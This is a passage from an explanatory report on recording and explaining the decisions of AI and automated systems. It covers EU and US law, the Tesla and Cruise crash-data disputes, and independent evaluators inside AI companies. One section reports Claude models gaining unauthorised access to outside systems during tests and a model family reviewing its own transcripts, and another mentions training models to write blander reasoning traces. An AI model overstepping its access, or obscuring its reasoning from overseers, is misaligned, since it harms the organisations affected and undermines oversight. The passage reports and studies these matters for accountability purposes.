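| Audience | Investigators, auditors and authorities | The person who used the system or whom the decision affects |
| Content | Inputs, outputs, actions, versions and times | The main reasons, and what would have changed the result |
| Timing | While the system runs, before anyone knows of a problem | With the decision, or when the person asks |
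| Detail | Enough to reconstruct the run | No more than the person can use |
| Access | Restricted | Given to the person |
| Test of success | The record is complete and unaltered | The person understands it and can act on it |

A duty to keep records needs a list of what to record, like the 15 data elements specified for event data recorders in American cars, because no record is complete in an absolute sense. An inspector can check a log against that list even if the log is hard to read. An explanation, however, has to suit its reader, because the same paragraph might help a lawyer challenge a decision but baffle a teenager.

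### What Rose heard and what the recorder kept

In the invented care-robot case by Winfield and colleagues, the robot's spoken requests for help were good records because they showed investigators that the robot had detected its lost connection and tried to report it. They were bad explanations because Rose, the robot's user, probably didn't understand them. More technical detail would have made the log more useful to investigators but the requests harder for Rose to understand.

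A useful message would have explained that, because of the fault, the robot couldn't call anyone if Rose fell. She might then have reconsidered climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard. Alerting an engineer, as the investigators recommended, would get the connection repaired, but until then Rose would still need to know that she couldn't rely on the robot to call for help.

After the accident, Rose and the investigators would again need different things. The table extends the story to show how the material might be divided:

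| Subject | What the recorder stores | What Rose is told | What the investigators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Wifi status and signal strength, with times | The robot had lost its connection when you fell, so it couldn't call for help | The full 24 hours of data, and any logs from the hub |
| Sensors | Readings and camera images | Its sensors weren't working properly, almost certainly because of the disinfectant | The readings and images, the cleaning routine, and the robot itself |
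| The fall | Nothing | The robot didn't detect your fall | The gap in the record, with statements from Rose, her neighbour and the paramedic |
| Remedy | Nothing | The robot will get a second way to call for help, and will remind you to wear your bracelet | The evidence behind each recommendation |

Rose's column contains no images or names. She doesn't need to know which cleaner wiped the robot, especially since the retirement complex had told the cleaner to do it, but the investigators do because they have to interview the cleaner.

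The recorder never captured some of what Rose is told. The team learned about the disinfectant from the cleaner, so on the first day it could honestly have told her only that the robot hadn't detected the fall and that nobody yet knew why. The recorder had to be running before the fall, but a law that demanded a full explanation immediately afterward would encourage guesses.

Rose couldn't have learned much more by asking the robot. It never decided to ignore her, so its log contained no decision or reason. "I didn't detect a fall" would have been true, but she already knew roughly that. The investigators could learn more because why-because analysis includes "unevents", things that should have happened but didn't. They found that the robot was probably too far away to hear Rose, its own sensors were damaged, and data from the sensors around the flat weren't arriving. To list these unevents,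 the team had to know what the robot was supposed to do as well as what it did.

### Separate scales for users and investigators

The engineering body IEEE (2022) published a standard, IEEE 7001-2021, for measuring the transparency of autonomous systems separately for each group of people who need it. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, users need a simple way to understand what a system is doing and why, while investigators need to trace the internal processes that may have led to an accident.

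Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, set out shortened versions of the draft levels for robots:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that captures and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and commands to the motors |
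| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The same log, with reasons for the decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a level 4 log must contain everything from levels 2 and 3. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a manufacturer can offer the simulation instead of the manual. This makes sense because users want one explanation that works for them, while investigators need each kind of data to check the others.

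A system can score well on one scale and poorly on the other. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a manual and no recorder could pass. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want manufacturers to report its level for every group.

Their invented example of a vacuum cleaner for hospitals shows how a company might choose what to provide. Users get a manual and an online visual guide, and investigators get a level 3 log. The company leaves out both question functions because the machine has only a few behaviours, which it signals with lights and sounds. It also leaves reasons out of the log because the machine does so little and doesn't learn. A care robot would be a much stronger candidate for all three features.

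The two scales overlap because the user's "why" function and the investigator's level 4 log both need the system's reasons. In a robot with hand-written rules, one field could supply both. With an opaque model, both groups would get a statement that may not reflect what caused the action. The people drafting the standard discussed whether a plain log was enough or needed some interpretation, which could introduce its own errors. A sensible recorder would store the stated reason separately from the raw readings so that investigators can compare them.

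Winfield and colleagues want a care robot to answer questions such as "What would you do if I fell down?" On the day of the accident, Rose's robot might have replied that it would call for help. The reply would have correctly described how the robot was designed to act, but would have been wrong about its condition that day. An investigator could find the mistake by checking the reply against the wifi record, but Rose would have had no reason to doubt it. A fluent answer can therefore be worse than none, since the paper cites research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

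The "why" function would break the one-way rule in the draft recorder standard by Winfield and colleagues. Engineers could largely avoid this by running the function on a separate device, such as Rose's tablet, with a read-only copy of the log. A fault in the function then couldn't alter the original record or the robot's movements.

### What EU law gives each reader

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed record-keeping and "provision of information to users" as distinct requirements (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*). "Users" meant the organisations that use a system, which the final Act calls deployers. Article 86 of the final Act gives a separate right to people whom the system affects.

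Under Article 13, the recruitment tool's provider must design it so that the employer can interpret its output, and must supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant has grounds to think it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

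A good explanation for a rejected applicant might be that the tool ranked them 40th out of 200 and the recruiter interviewed only the top 20. The employer could give this explanation without understanding how the model produced the ranking, but it would have to know what the recruiter saw and did with the list. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a recruitment tool to log that, so an employer that keeps only the required logs may be unable to explain its own decision.

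The time limits don't match either. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, while the employer may delete its logs after six months if that period suits the tool's purpose. An applicant who asks in the seventh month may still have a right to an explanation, but the employer may no longer have the logs that would support it.

Article 86 covers only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. Care robots aren't listed there, so Rose would probably have no right under Article 86 to learn why the robot failed her, even if other EU rules required it to store safety data. The article will have little practical effect before December 2027.

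The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gave people a right to information about automated decisions years before the AI Act introduced logging duties. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the AI Act can also apply when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output.

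### The customer who couldn't get a €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what Article 15(1)(h) requires. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

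An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that this wasn't enough. The city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce its decision, so CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that went into her score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

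The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. Together with the other information, the list would have been close to the record an investigator would use. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to it.

The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so the agency couldn't meet its duty by handing over only a formula or a detailed description of every step. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be enough.

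An invented lender shows how much shorter that can be. It starts every applicant at 480 points, adds 12 for each year at their current address and 8 for each year with the same bank, and accepts anyone who reaches 560. An applicant has two years at the address and four with the bank:

- **Record:** 480 + (12 × 2) + (8 × 4) = 536, with the data, the version of the formula and the time.
- **Explanation:** "We would have accepted you if you had lived at your address for four years instead of two."

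The applicant can use the second line without seeing the first. If they have in fact lived there for five years, they know what to dispute. An investigator needs the first line, because the second doesn't show which formula the lender used or whether it added up correctly.

The agency also argued that it couldn't tell CK more without revealing a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket exclusion. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

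This arrangement is better than the one an Australian applicant faced. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) reports that the applicant asked how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy and got no answer, because the system belonged to another company and was protected intellectual property.

The judgment left CK in a weaker position when it came to checking the explanation. The Viennese court had worried that a right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give false ones. The Court of Justice answered that the agency must explain any difference between the score it sent her and the assessment that led to the refusal, and that she could use the general right of access to check her own data. But it didn't say that she must receive the expert's list, so she may have to rely on an authority to check whether the explanation is true.

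### Is a good record enough?

Cobbe and colleagues would put most of the effort into records. They start from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies and imposes no general duty to give reasons. Judges usually ask whether an official followed a proper process, for instance by considering everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can ask the same about an automated decision, without understanding the model's inner workings, by examining which factors the designers chose, what training data they used and what input the system received in that case.

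Cobbe and colleagues call a system *reviewable* if its records make it possible to check the whole process, from the decision to buy the system through to its effects. The records should cover what people did as well as what the software did, because the fault often lies outside the model. A perfectly explained credit model can still be the wrong tool for deciding who gets a phone. They also object that explanations shift work onto the people affected, who have to understand and challenge a system they never chose.

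People can't detect some faults from their own cases alone. In the Apple Card case, which Cobbe and colleagues mention, regulators investigated complaints that an algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. A woman couldn't have discovered such a pattern from a sensible explanation of her own limit, because finding it would require comparing many customers' records.

But records can't replace explanations, because most records will never be reviewed. CK's case reached the courts because she asked for an explanation and got one that didn't fit the refusal. The person affected may also know something that no log contains, for example that a debt in the file belongs to a neighbour with the same name. An explanation gives them a chance to point out the mistake.

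Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that society usually demands an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be of some use, and there is reason to suspect an error. For now, they would ask AI systems to explain themselves wherever the law would ask a person to. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the result, and why two similar cases ended differently.

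Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that explaining a decision is different from revealing a system's inner workings. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can change only the applicant's race and run the system again. That weakens a common argument for separating the two duties, that companies can log an opaque model but can't explain it. They can often explain a particular decision by experiment, but only if they have the original inputs, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues want designers to store data from each decision. People can often reconstruct their reasons later, though not always accurately, whereas an AI system keeps only what its designers planned to keep.

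Explaining a decision by changing one factor and seeing whether the outcome changes was easier with the credit models of 2017 than it is with AI agents. A credit model usually has a fixed set of named inputs, such as "income", but an agent's input may be fifty pages of emails, and somebody has to decide what counts as a factor before they can change it.

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) takes a position between the two. It defines *traceability* as establishing how a system worked, and how and why people created it, in a way that explains its behavior. The records have to connect the mechanical events to the human decisions behind them. In the wrong-payment example, a traceable log would link the missing note to the developer who shortened the limit on tool replies, and to the reason for the change. Priya can get the money back without this information, but whoever has to prevent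 a repeat needs it.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) argues that even an excellent traced record cannot settle whether an action was justified. An employer may have a flawless log of a recruitment tool that rejected everyone over 50 exactly as its designers intended, but someone still has to judge the employer's reasons.

### Checking the explanation against the record

The main argument for separate duties is that each can then fulfil its own purpose. A regulator can require logs from an opaque model without waiting for researchers to make it interpretable. An explanation can leave out other customers' data, security details and the names of staff. If one document had to serve both purposes, companies would have a reason to write log entries that look good to customers. Or they might send a complainant ten thousand lines of log and claim to have been open. Cobbe and colleagues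 call this "strategic opacity", hiding something by presenting it in an inaccessible way.

When the two duties are separated, someone who receives only the explanation can't tell whether it is true or merely plausible, as CK's experience illustrates. The company has the record and wrote the explanation, and it may prefer a reason that the customer won't dispute.

An authority can solve part of the problem by testing the explanation on the recorded case. For the invented lender, it would rerun the logged version of the formula with four years at the address instead of two. If the result is still a refusal, the explanation was false.

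Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe a more general test. It treats the explanation as a small rule that predicts what the system would do if the inputs changed slightly. The authority makes many small changes to the recorded inputs and counts how often the rule's prediction matches the system's actual result:

Faithfulness = matching results ÷ changes tested

Suppose an authority tests 200 changes to one refused application, and the explanation predicts the right result for 184 of them. The explanation's overall faithfulness is 184 ÷ 200 = 92%, but if all 16 failures are among the 20 tests that changed the applicant's postcode, which the explanation didn't mention, it was wrong in 80% of those tests. The authority should therefore look at where an explanation fails as well as how often, and a company shouldn't be able to pass by testing only the factors it chose to mention.

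A postcode can also stand in for ethnicity. To test for that, the authority needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which a cautious lender may never have collected. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the law should let designers collect such data for testing and forbid any other use. Collecting it conflicts with the usual advice to store as little sensitive information as possible.

Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can already obtain all the information they need from a company, and their staff are bound by professional secrecy, so they can test an explanation without publishing the formula. But this remedy can be slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had decided in CK's favour, and the case then had to return to Vienna. A company that keeps logs for six months would have deleted them long before then. A complaint should stop the company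 from deleting the records behind the decision, and each explanation could include a reference number for the matching log entry.

Investigators sometimes want explanations too. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it happen. They suggest that the car could explain afterwards what it had observed and which road rules and signs it had acted on, giving investigators clues to the cause. The recorder should store those observations whether or not the car explains them. Any reasons that software composes after the crash should go into a separate entry, labelled with the time it was written, so that nobody mistakes them for data recorded before the crash.

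If a company has deleted the record of a decision, nobody can test its explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that under American law, a court can already draw conclusions against the side that could have supplied missing information, and a company can be liable for unreasonable record-keeping. Either rule would give a company a reason to keep the evidence for its explanations, even where no AI law requires a log.

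## Who should hold the records, and who may read them?

A court can hold missing evidence against a company only if someone can show that the evidence existed. After an AI failure, the company under investigation usually holds the log and may be the only party that knows what the log contains. Two car crashes, in Florida and San Francisco, led to long disputes over this problem.

### The file Tesla said it didn't have

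In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on drove through a stop sign and a flashing red light in Key Largo, Florida, at about 100 km/h and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver admitted he had been distracted.

Her family and Angulo sued. According to Electrek (2025), an electric-car news site that worked through the trial transcript, the car had packed its sensor video, EDR data and other readings into a single file within about three minutes of the crash. It sent the file to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. The police tried repeatedly to get the data but failed. The plaintiffs then hired Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, to recover data from the car's Autopilot computer, and the forensic evidence showed that the car had uploaded the file.

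Electrek accuses Tesla of years of deception, while Tesla said it had made a mistake and hadn't realised it had the data. The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* doesn't settle which account is right. In August 2025, the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the allegedly deleted data when discussing the punitive award, but the jury had also heard a good deal about Autopilot's design and name.

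Tesla said it would appeal, but first asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026).

Sending crash data to a server is sensible, but deleting the car's copy left the evidence only on one that Tesla alone could search, rather than also in a wreck that the police could seize. If the car had kept a small receipt with the file's name, time and hash, the police would have known what to ask for and could have checked that the file they received was unaltered.

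The lawsuit was also an unreliable way to uncover this. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. If Tesla had accepted, there would have been no trial transcript.

### What Cruise showed the regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about six metres.

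Cruise had video and a detailed log. The engineering consultancy Exponent later used the data to establish that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of staying where it was. The technical record was about as good as the one from Tempe.

The next day, Cruise's staff met officials from NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the staff had tried to play all of it over a video call, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud.

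The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise had also sent NHTSA a written report that left out the dragging. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Even if Quinn Emanuel's fairly charitable account is right, regulators depended on a video call to learn of a serious injury. Investigators need their own copy of the file and enough time to find details in it that nobody has pointed out to them.

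### Who owns the data?

The US law that ordered the study of how long EDRs should record, in 2015, also made the data in an EDR the property of the car's owner or, if the car is leased, the lessee. Under this part of it, the Driver Privacy Act, nobody else may retrieve the data unless one of these applies:

- a court or another authority with the power to do so orders it
- the owner or lessee consents
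- the NTSB or the Department of Transportation needs the data for an investigation, in which case it may not disclose personal details
- emergency services need the data to respond to a crash
- researchers use the data for traffic safety, without personal details

The Act covers only data kept in the recorder, and it uses Part 563's definition of an EDR, which excludes sound and video. It therefore gives an owner a clear right to five seconds of speed and brake readings, but not to a far more useful file like the one on Tesla's server.

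An AI agent's log is hard to assign to a single owner. The log of the wrong payment contains Priya's request, Harlow's bank details, a record of how quickly Tom approved the payment, and the agent developer's confidential instructions. All four have some claim to the log, but none should be able to destroy it. The Act's list of exceptions is a better model than its property rule because it sets out who may read the data and for what purpose.

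### The order to keep ChatGPT users' conversations

When a court orders a company to preserve all its logs, people who have nothing to do with the dispute can lose their privacy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission. In May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, since some might contain evidence of copying. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it, but the order required it to keep the deleted chats of most ChatGPT users, who weren't parties to the case.

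In October 2025 the judge ended OpenAI's duty to save new chats, effective 26 September, but the chats already saved stayed available for the case. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had wanted to search these conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones. That would have exposed fewer people, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's search. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation shows how much such a search can miss.

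Removing names from the records protects privacy only partly, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages, and a few such details can identify someone.

An order after an AI incident can usually be much narrower. Investigators of the wrong payment would need a few weeks of one agent's logs and the model version it used. If they later wanted to look for similar failures among other customers, they could start with a search that returns only a count.

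### How long providers keep data

Unless a provider is ordered to keep records, its retention policy determines which ones remain. In 2025, OpenAI kept data businesses sent through its API for up to 30 days by default, to check for abuse. Anthropic announced that August that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allowed it to train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Google's Gemini app deleted users' activity after 18 months unless they chose a different period.

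The companies set these retention periods to suit training, abuse checks and privacy. As a result, investigators have far less time to find a failure when a person refuses to let Anthropic train on their chats.

Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reason to want a *zero-retention* contract, under which the provider doesn't store their inputs and outputs after answering the request. The Times order didn't apply to OpenAI's zero-retention customers, so OpenAI had none of their data to hand over. But if an agent fails under such a contract, the customer's log is the only record, and the provider can't check it. These customers therefore need a recorder more than others do.

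The provider could still store the time, the model version, the serving conditions and a hash of each input and output without keeping the text. If the customer later produced its log, investigators could check it against the hashes and would have most of what they needed for a replay.

### Five possible custodians

The company that runs the system can keep the log most cheaply and understands it best. It also has the strongest reason to lose the log or show only part of it.

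**The user** has the opposite interest. Letting the user hold the records works for a car's EDR because the owner has the car and anyone can buy the tool to read it. It works badly when the user is also at fault, since a driver who was looking at a phone may want the car scrapped and the data lost. It also doesn't help third parties such as Elaine Herzberg, who was neither the owner nor the user of the car that killed her.

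**An independent third party**, such as a specialist storage firm, has no stake in the accident, but it may hesitate to report missing data if the AI company pays it, as an auditor may hesitate to upset a client. A firm with many customers' logs would also be an attractive target for hackers.

If a public authority holds the records, others can't easily refuse it access. But a government that routinely received every agent's log could see a great deal of people's private lives and business dealings, and some governments would use the logs for policing. Few agencies could store or search that much data.

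**Sealed storage** tries to avoid these problems by encrypting the log and opening it only after an incident. The difficulty is who keeps the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide one in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. Draw the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and give each of three parties one point on it:

| Holder | Point on the line |
|---|---|
| Company | x = 1, y = 10 |
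| Users' representative | x = 2, y = 13 |
| Public investigator | x = 3, y = 16 |

Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. For example, the users' representative and the investigator find that y rises by 3 for each step in x, so the key, the value of y at x = 0, is 13 − 6 = 7. One point alone is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. The company can't block an investigation that the other two support, and the investigator can't go through people's data alone. When the retention period ends, the parties can destroy their shares, which makes every copy of the log unreadable.

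Sealed storage fails if the company leaves out the important entries, and nobody can check for omissions without opening it. Someone also has to recognise that an incident has happened. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in June 2026 but didn't treat them as an incident. With near misses, there may be no injured person to ask for the key.

Two partial copies held by different custodians are usually safer than a single perfect copy, because every custodian fails in a different way. For an ordinary business agent, it is probably enough for the customer and the provider each to keep a log and deposit its hashes elsewhere. Sealed storage takes more work and makes most sense where a failure could hurt people who have no log of their own, as with driverless cars and care robots.

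### Keeping recordings away from blame

The pilots who objected to Warren's recorder worried about who would listen to it, and aviation rules have since restricted access. Under Annex 13, countries are not to release cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than the investigation, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and future ones.

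Under US law, the NTSB may not release a cockpit recording to the public, though it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. In a lawsuit, a judge must first listen to the recording in private, and may release it to the parties only if the transcript isn't enough for a fair trial. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use the recording to fine a pilot or take away their licence. Nobody can use the NTSB's report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a claim for damages.

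These rules protect recordings of people speaking at work much more strongly than they protect instrument readings such as speed and altitude, and a claimant can still use other evidence to prove the same facts in court.

The case for extending the protection to AI is weaker than it looks, because most of an agent's log isn't private speech. A tool call, for example, is more like an altitude reading than a cockpit conversation. If the law had kept Tesla's crash file out of court, the Benavides family would have lost important evidence that no independent body had obtained for them. Aviation can restrict litigants' access to recordings partly because the NTSB has already examined them and published the facts.

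Reasoning traces are a harder case. A model doesn't hold back for fear of dismissal, so it doesn't need the kind of protection pilots have. But its developer might worry about how a trace would sound to a jury, and could train the model to write blander ones. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning is a warning of what such training could do. A limited rule might help, such as one that let a court see the trace but barred lawyers from presenting it as a confession by the company.

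Aviation's protections for people carry over best to AI. Tom should be able to tell a safety investigator that he approves forty payments a day without reading them, and his employer should not be able to use that statement to dismiss him. Investigators' conclusions could also stay out of damages claims. The raw log of inputs, actions and times should remain available to both investigators and courts.

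### Outsiders inside the AI companies

For the most capable models, the evidence includes the model and its training data, which no developer is likely to deposit with anyone else. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders examine them on site.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found the fourth in a set that the search had missed.

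Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. As with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model was reviewing the conduct of models from its own family, so an outside check is worthwhile. The fourth incident is good evidence for bringing in outsiders, because Anthropic noticed the gap in its search only when it had to prepare the transcripts for others.

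METR is investigating these incidents under an extendable eight-week agreement, whereas Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. Anthropic says that METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to host evaluators whose work isn't tied to a particular incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and in extracts from Apollo Research's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

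| Team | What it may examine | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic: six people | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Information in categories fixed beforehand; Anthropic decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI: six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
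| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks | A handful of models, their raw reasoning traces, selected tests, many old transcripts | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The last restriction matters for incidents because an internal research model powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor could study such a model but not publish anything about it. The full report would go only to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

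Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

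Without access to Slack messages, an investigator would lack important evidence. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB needed to know how Uber supervised its operators, and that information is much more likely to appear in messages between employees than in system logs.

### What a right to redact does in practice

Anthropic could veto or redact any part of a METR review published in October 2026, but did neither, according to the review itself, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had much deeper access for its next report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR discloses this at the top of that report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

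The October review relied only on Anthropic's own report, so there was less to withhold. The right to redact matters more when an outsider sees more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive. The redactions in the November report covered commercially sensitive information.

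A UK House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Commercial secrecy is a fair reason not to publish something, but a much weaker reason not to show it in confidence to a body that doesn't build AI. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction over the credit agency's trade secrets.

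In each of these arrangements, METR, Apollo and Transluce are allowed to tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI turned down. These disclosures stop a company from passing off a heavily redacted report as complete, though they don't replace the missing evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to Anthropic's staff, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. A bigger team with stricter rules on conflicts of interest could address the first two objections, but the third would apply to any evaluator that needs the company's permission to be there. Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks, but a bank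 can't withdraw its examiners' access.

### Proposals for a public investigator

METR has asked for more than it has been given so far. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its proposal that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to:

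- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read the complete transcripts
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents
- ideally, have models retrained without parts of that data, to see whether the behaviour disappears

OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face inquiry excluded questions about training, so the last two items would have filled the inquiry's largest gap. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Companies could adopt METR's proposal immediately, without a new public body, but adoption would be voluntary.

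In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a public body called the "National Algorithms Safety Board", modelled partly on the NTSB. The NTSB can subpoena documents and testimony, so it doesn't have to rely on a company's voluntary cooperation. An AI board with the same power could order a developer to preserve the logs and the exact model version on the first day, and could have ordered Cruise to hand over the video file.

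The United States has tried something close to this for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts to study major attacks. In its 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft, the board severely criticized the company's security culture. But it had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate. It also belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A board for AI would need its powers and its members' terms written into law.

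## Should recorders be mandatory?

A public investigator with the power to demand any record still can't obtain one that a company never made. The law could require companies to make such records, but whether that is worth the trouble depends partly on what they would record anyway.

### Why companies may record too little

A company pays for its own recorder, but other people get much of the benefit. Suppose a recorder costs £50,000 a year to run. The company has a 5% chance of a serious failure each year, and finding the cause would save it £400,000 by preventing repeats. It would also save ten other companies that use the same software £200,000 each.

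- **The company's expected benefit:** 5% × £400,000 = £20,000 a year
- **Everyone's expected benefit:** 5% × (£400,000 + 10 × £200,000) = £120,000 a year

The recorder is worth more than twice its price, yet the company would lose £30,000 a year by running it. The company could lose more in a lawsuit, because its £20,000 benefit would disappear if the log proved it at fault and added £400,000 to the compensation it had to pay. The party that decides what to record is often the one with the most to gain from missing evidence.

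Records are also more useful in a common format. A company that sees one strange failure can't tell whether it was a fluke. An investigator who compares fifty companies' logs might find that every such failure followed the same software update. But a single company has little reason to pay to make its records comparable with its rivals'.

Companies have their own reasons to keep logs. Developers need them to fix bugs, and a careful company may need them to show that it wasn't to blame. OpenAI had over a thousand transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, although no AI law required it to keep them. The case for a mandate depends on how much companies would record without one, and American cars are a test case.

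### What happened with American cars

NHTSA's 2006 standard for EDRs let carmakers decide whether to fit one. The agency expected about 85% of new light vehicles to have an EDR by model year 2010, and the actual share was about 92%. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2012) nevertheless proposed a mandate, because the agency believed carmakers would never voluntarily fit recorders in the other 8%.

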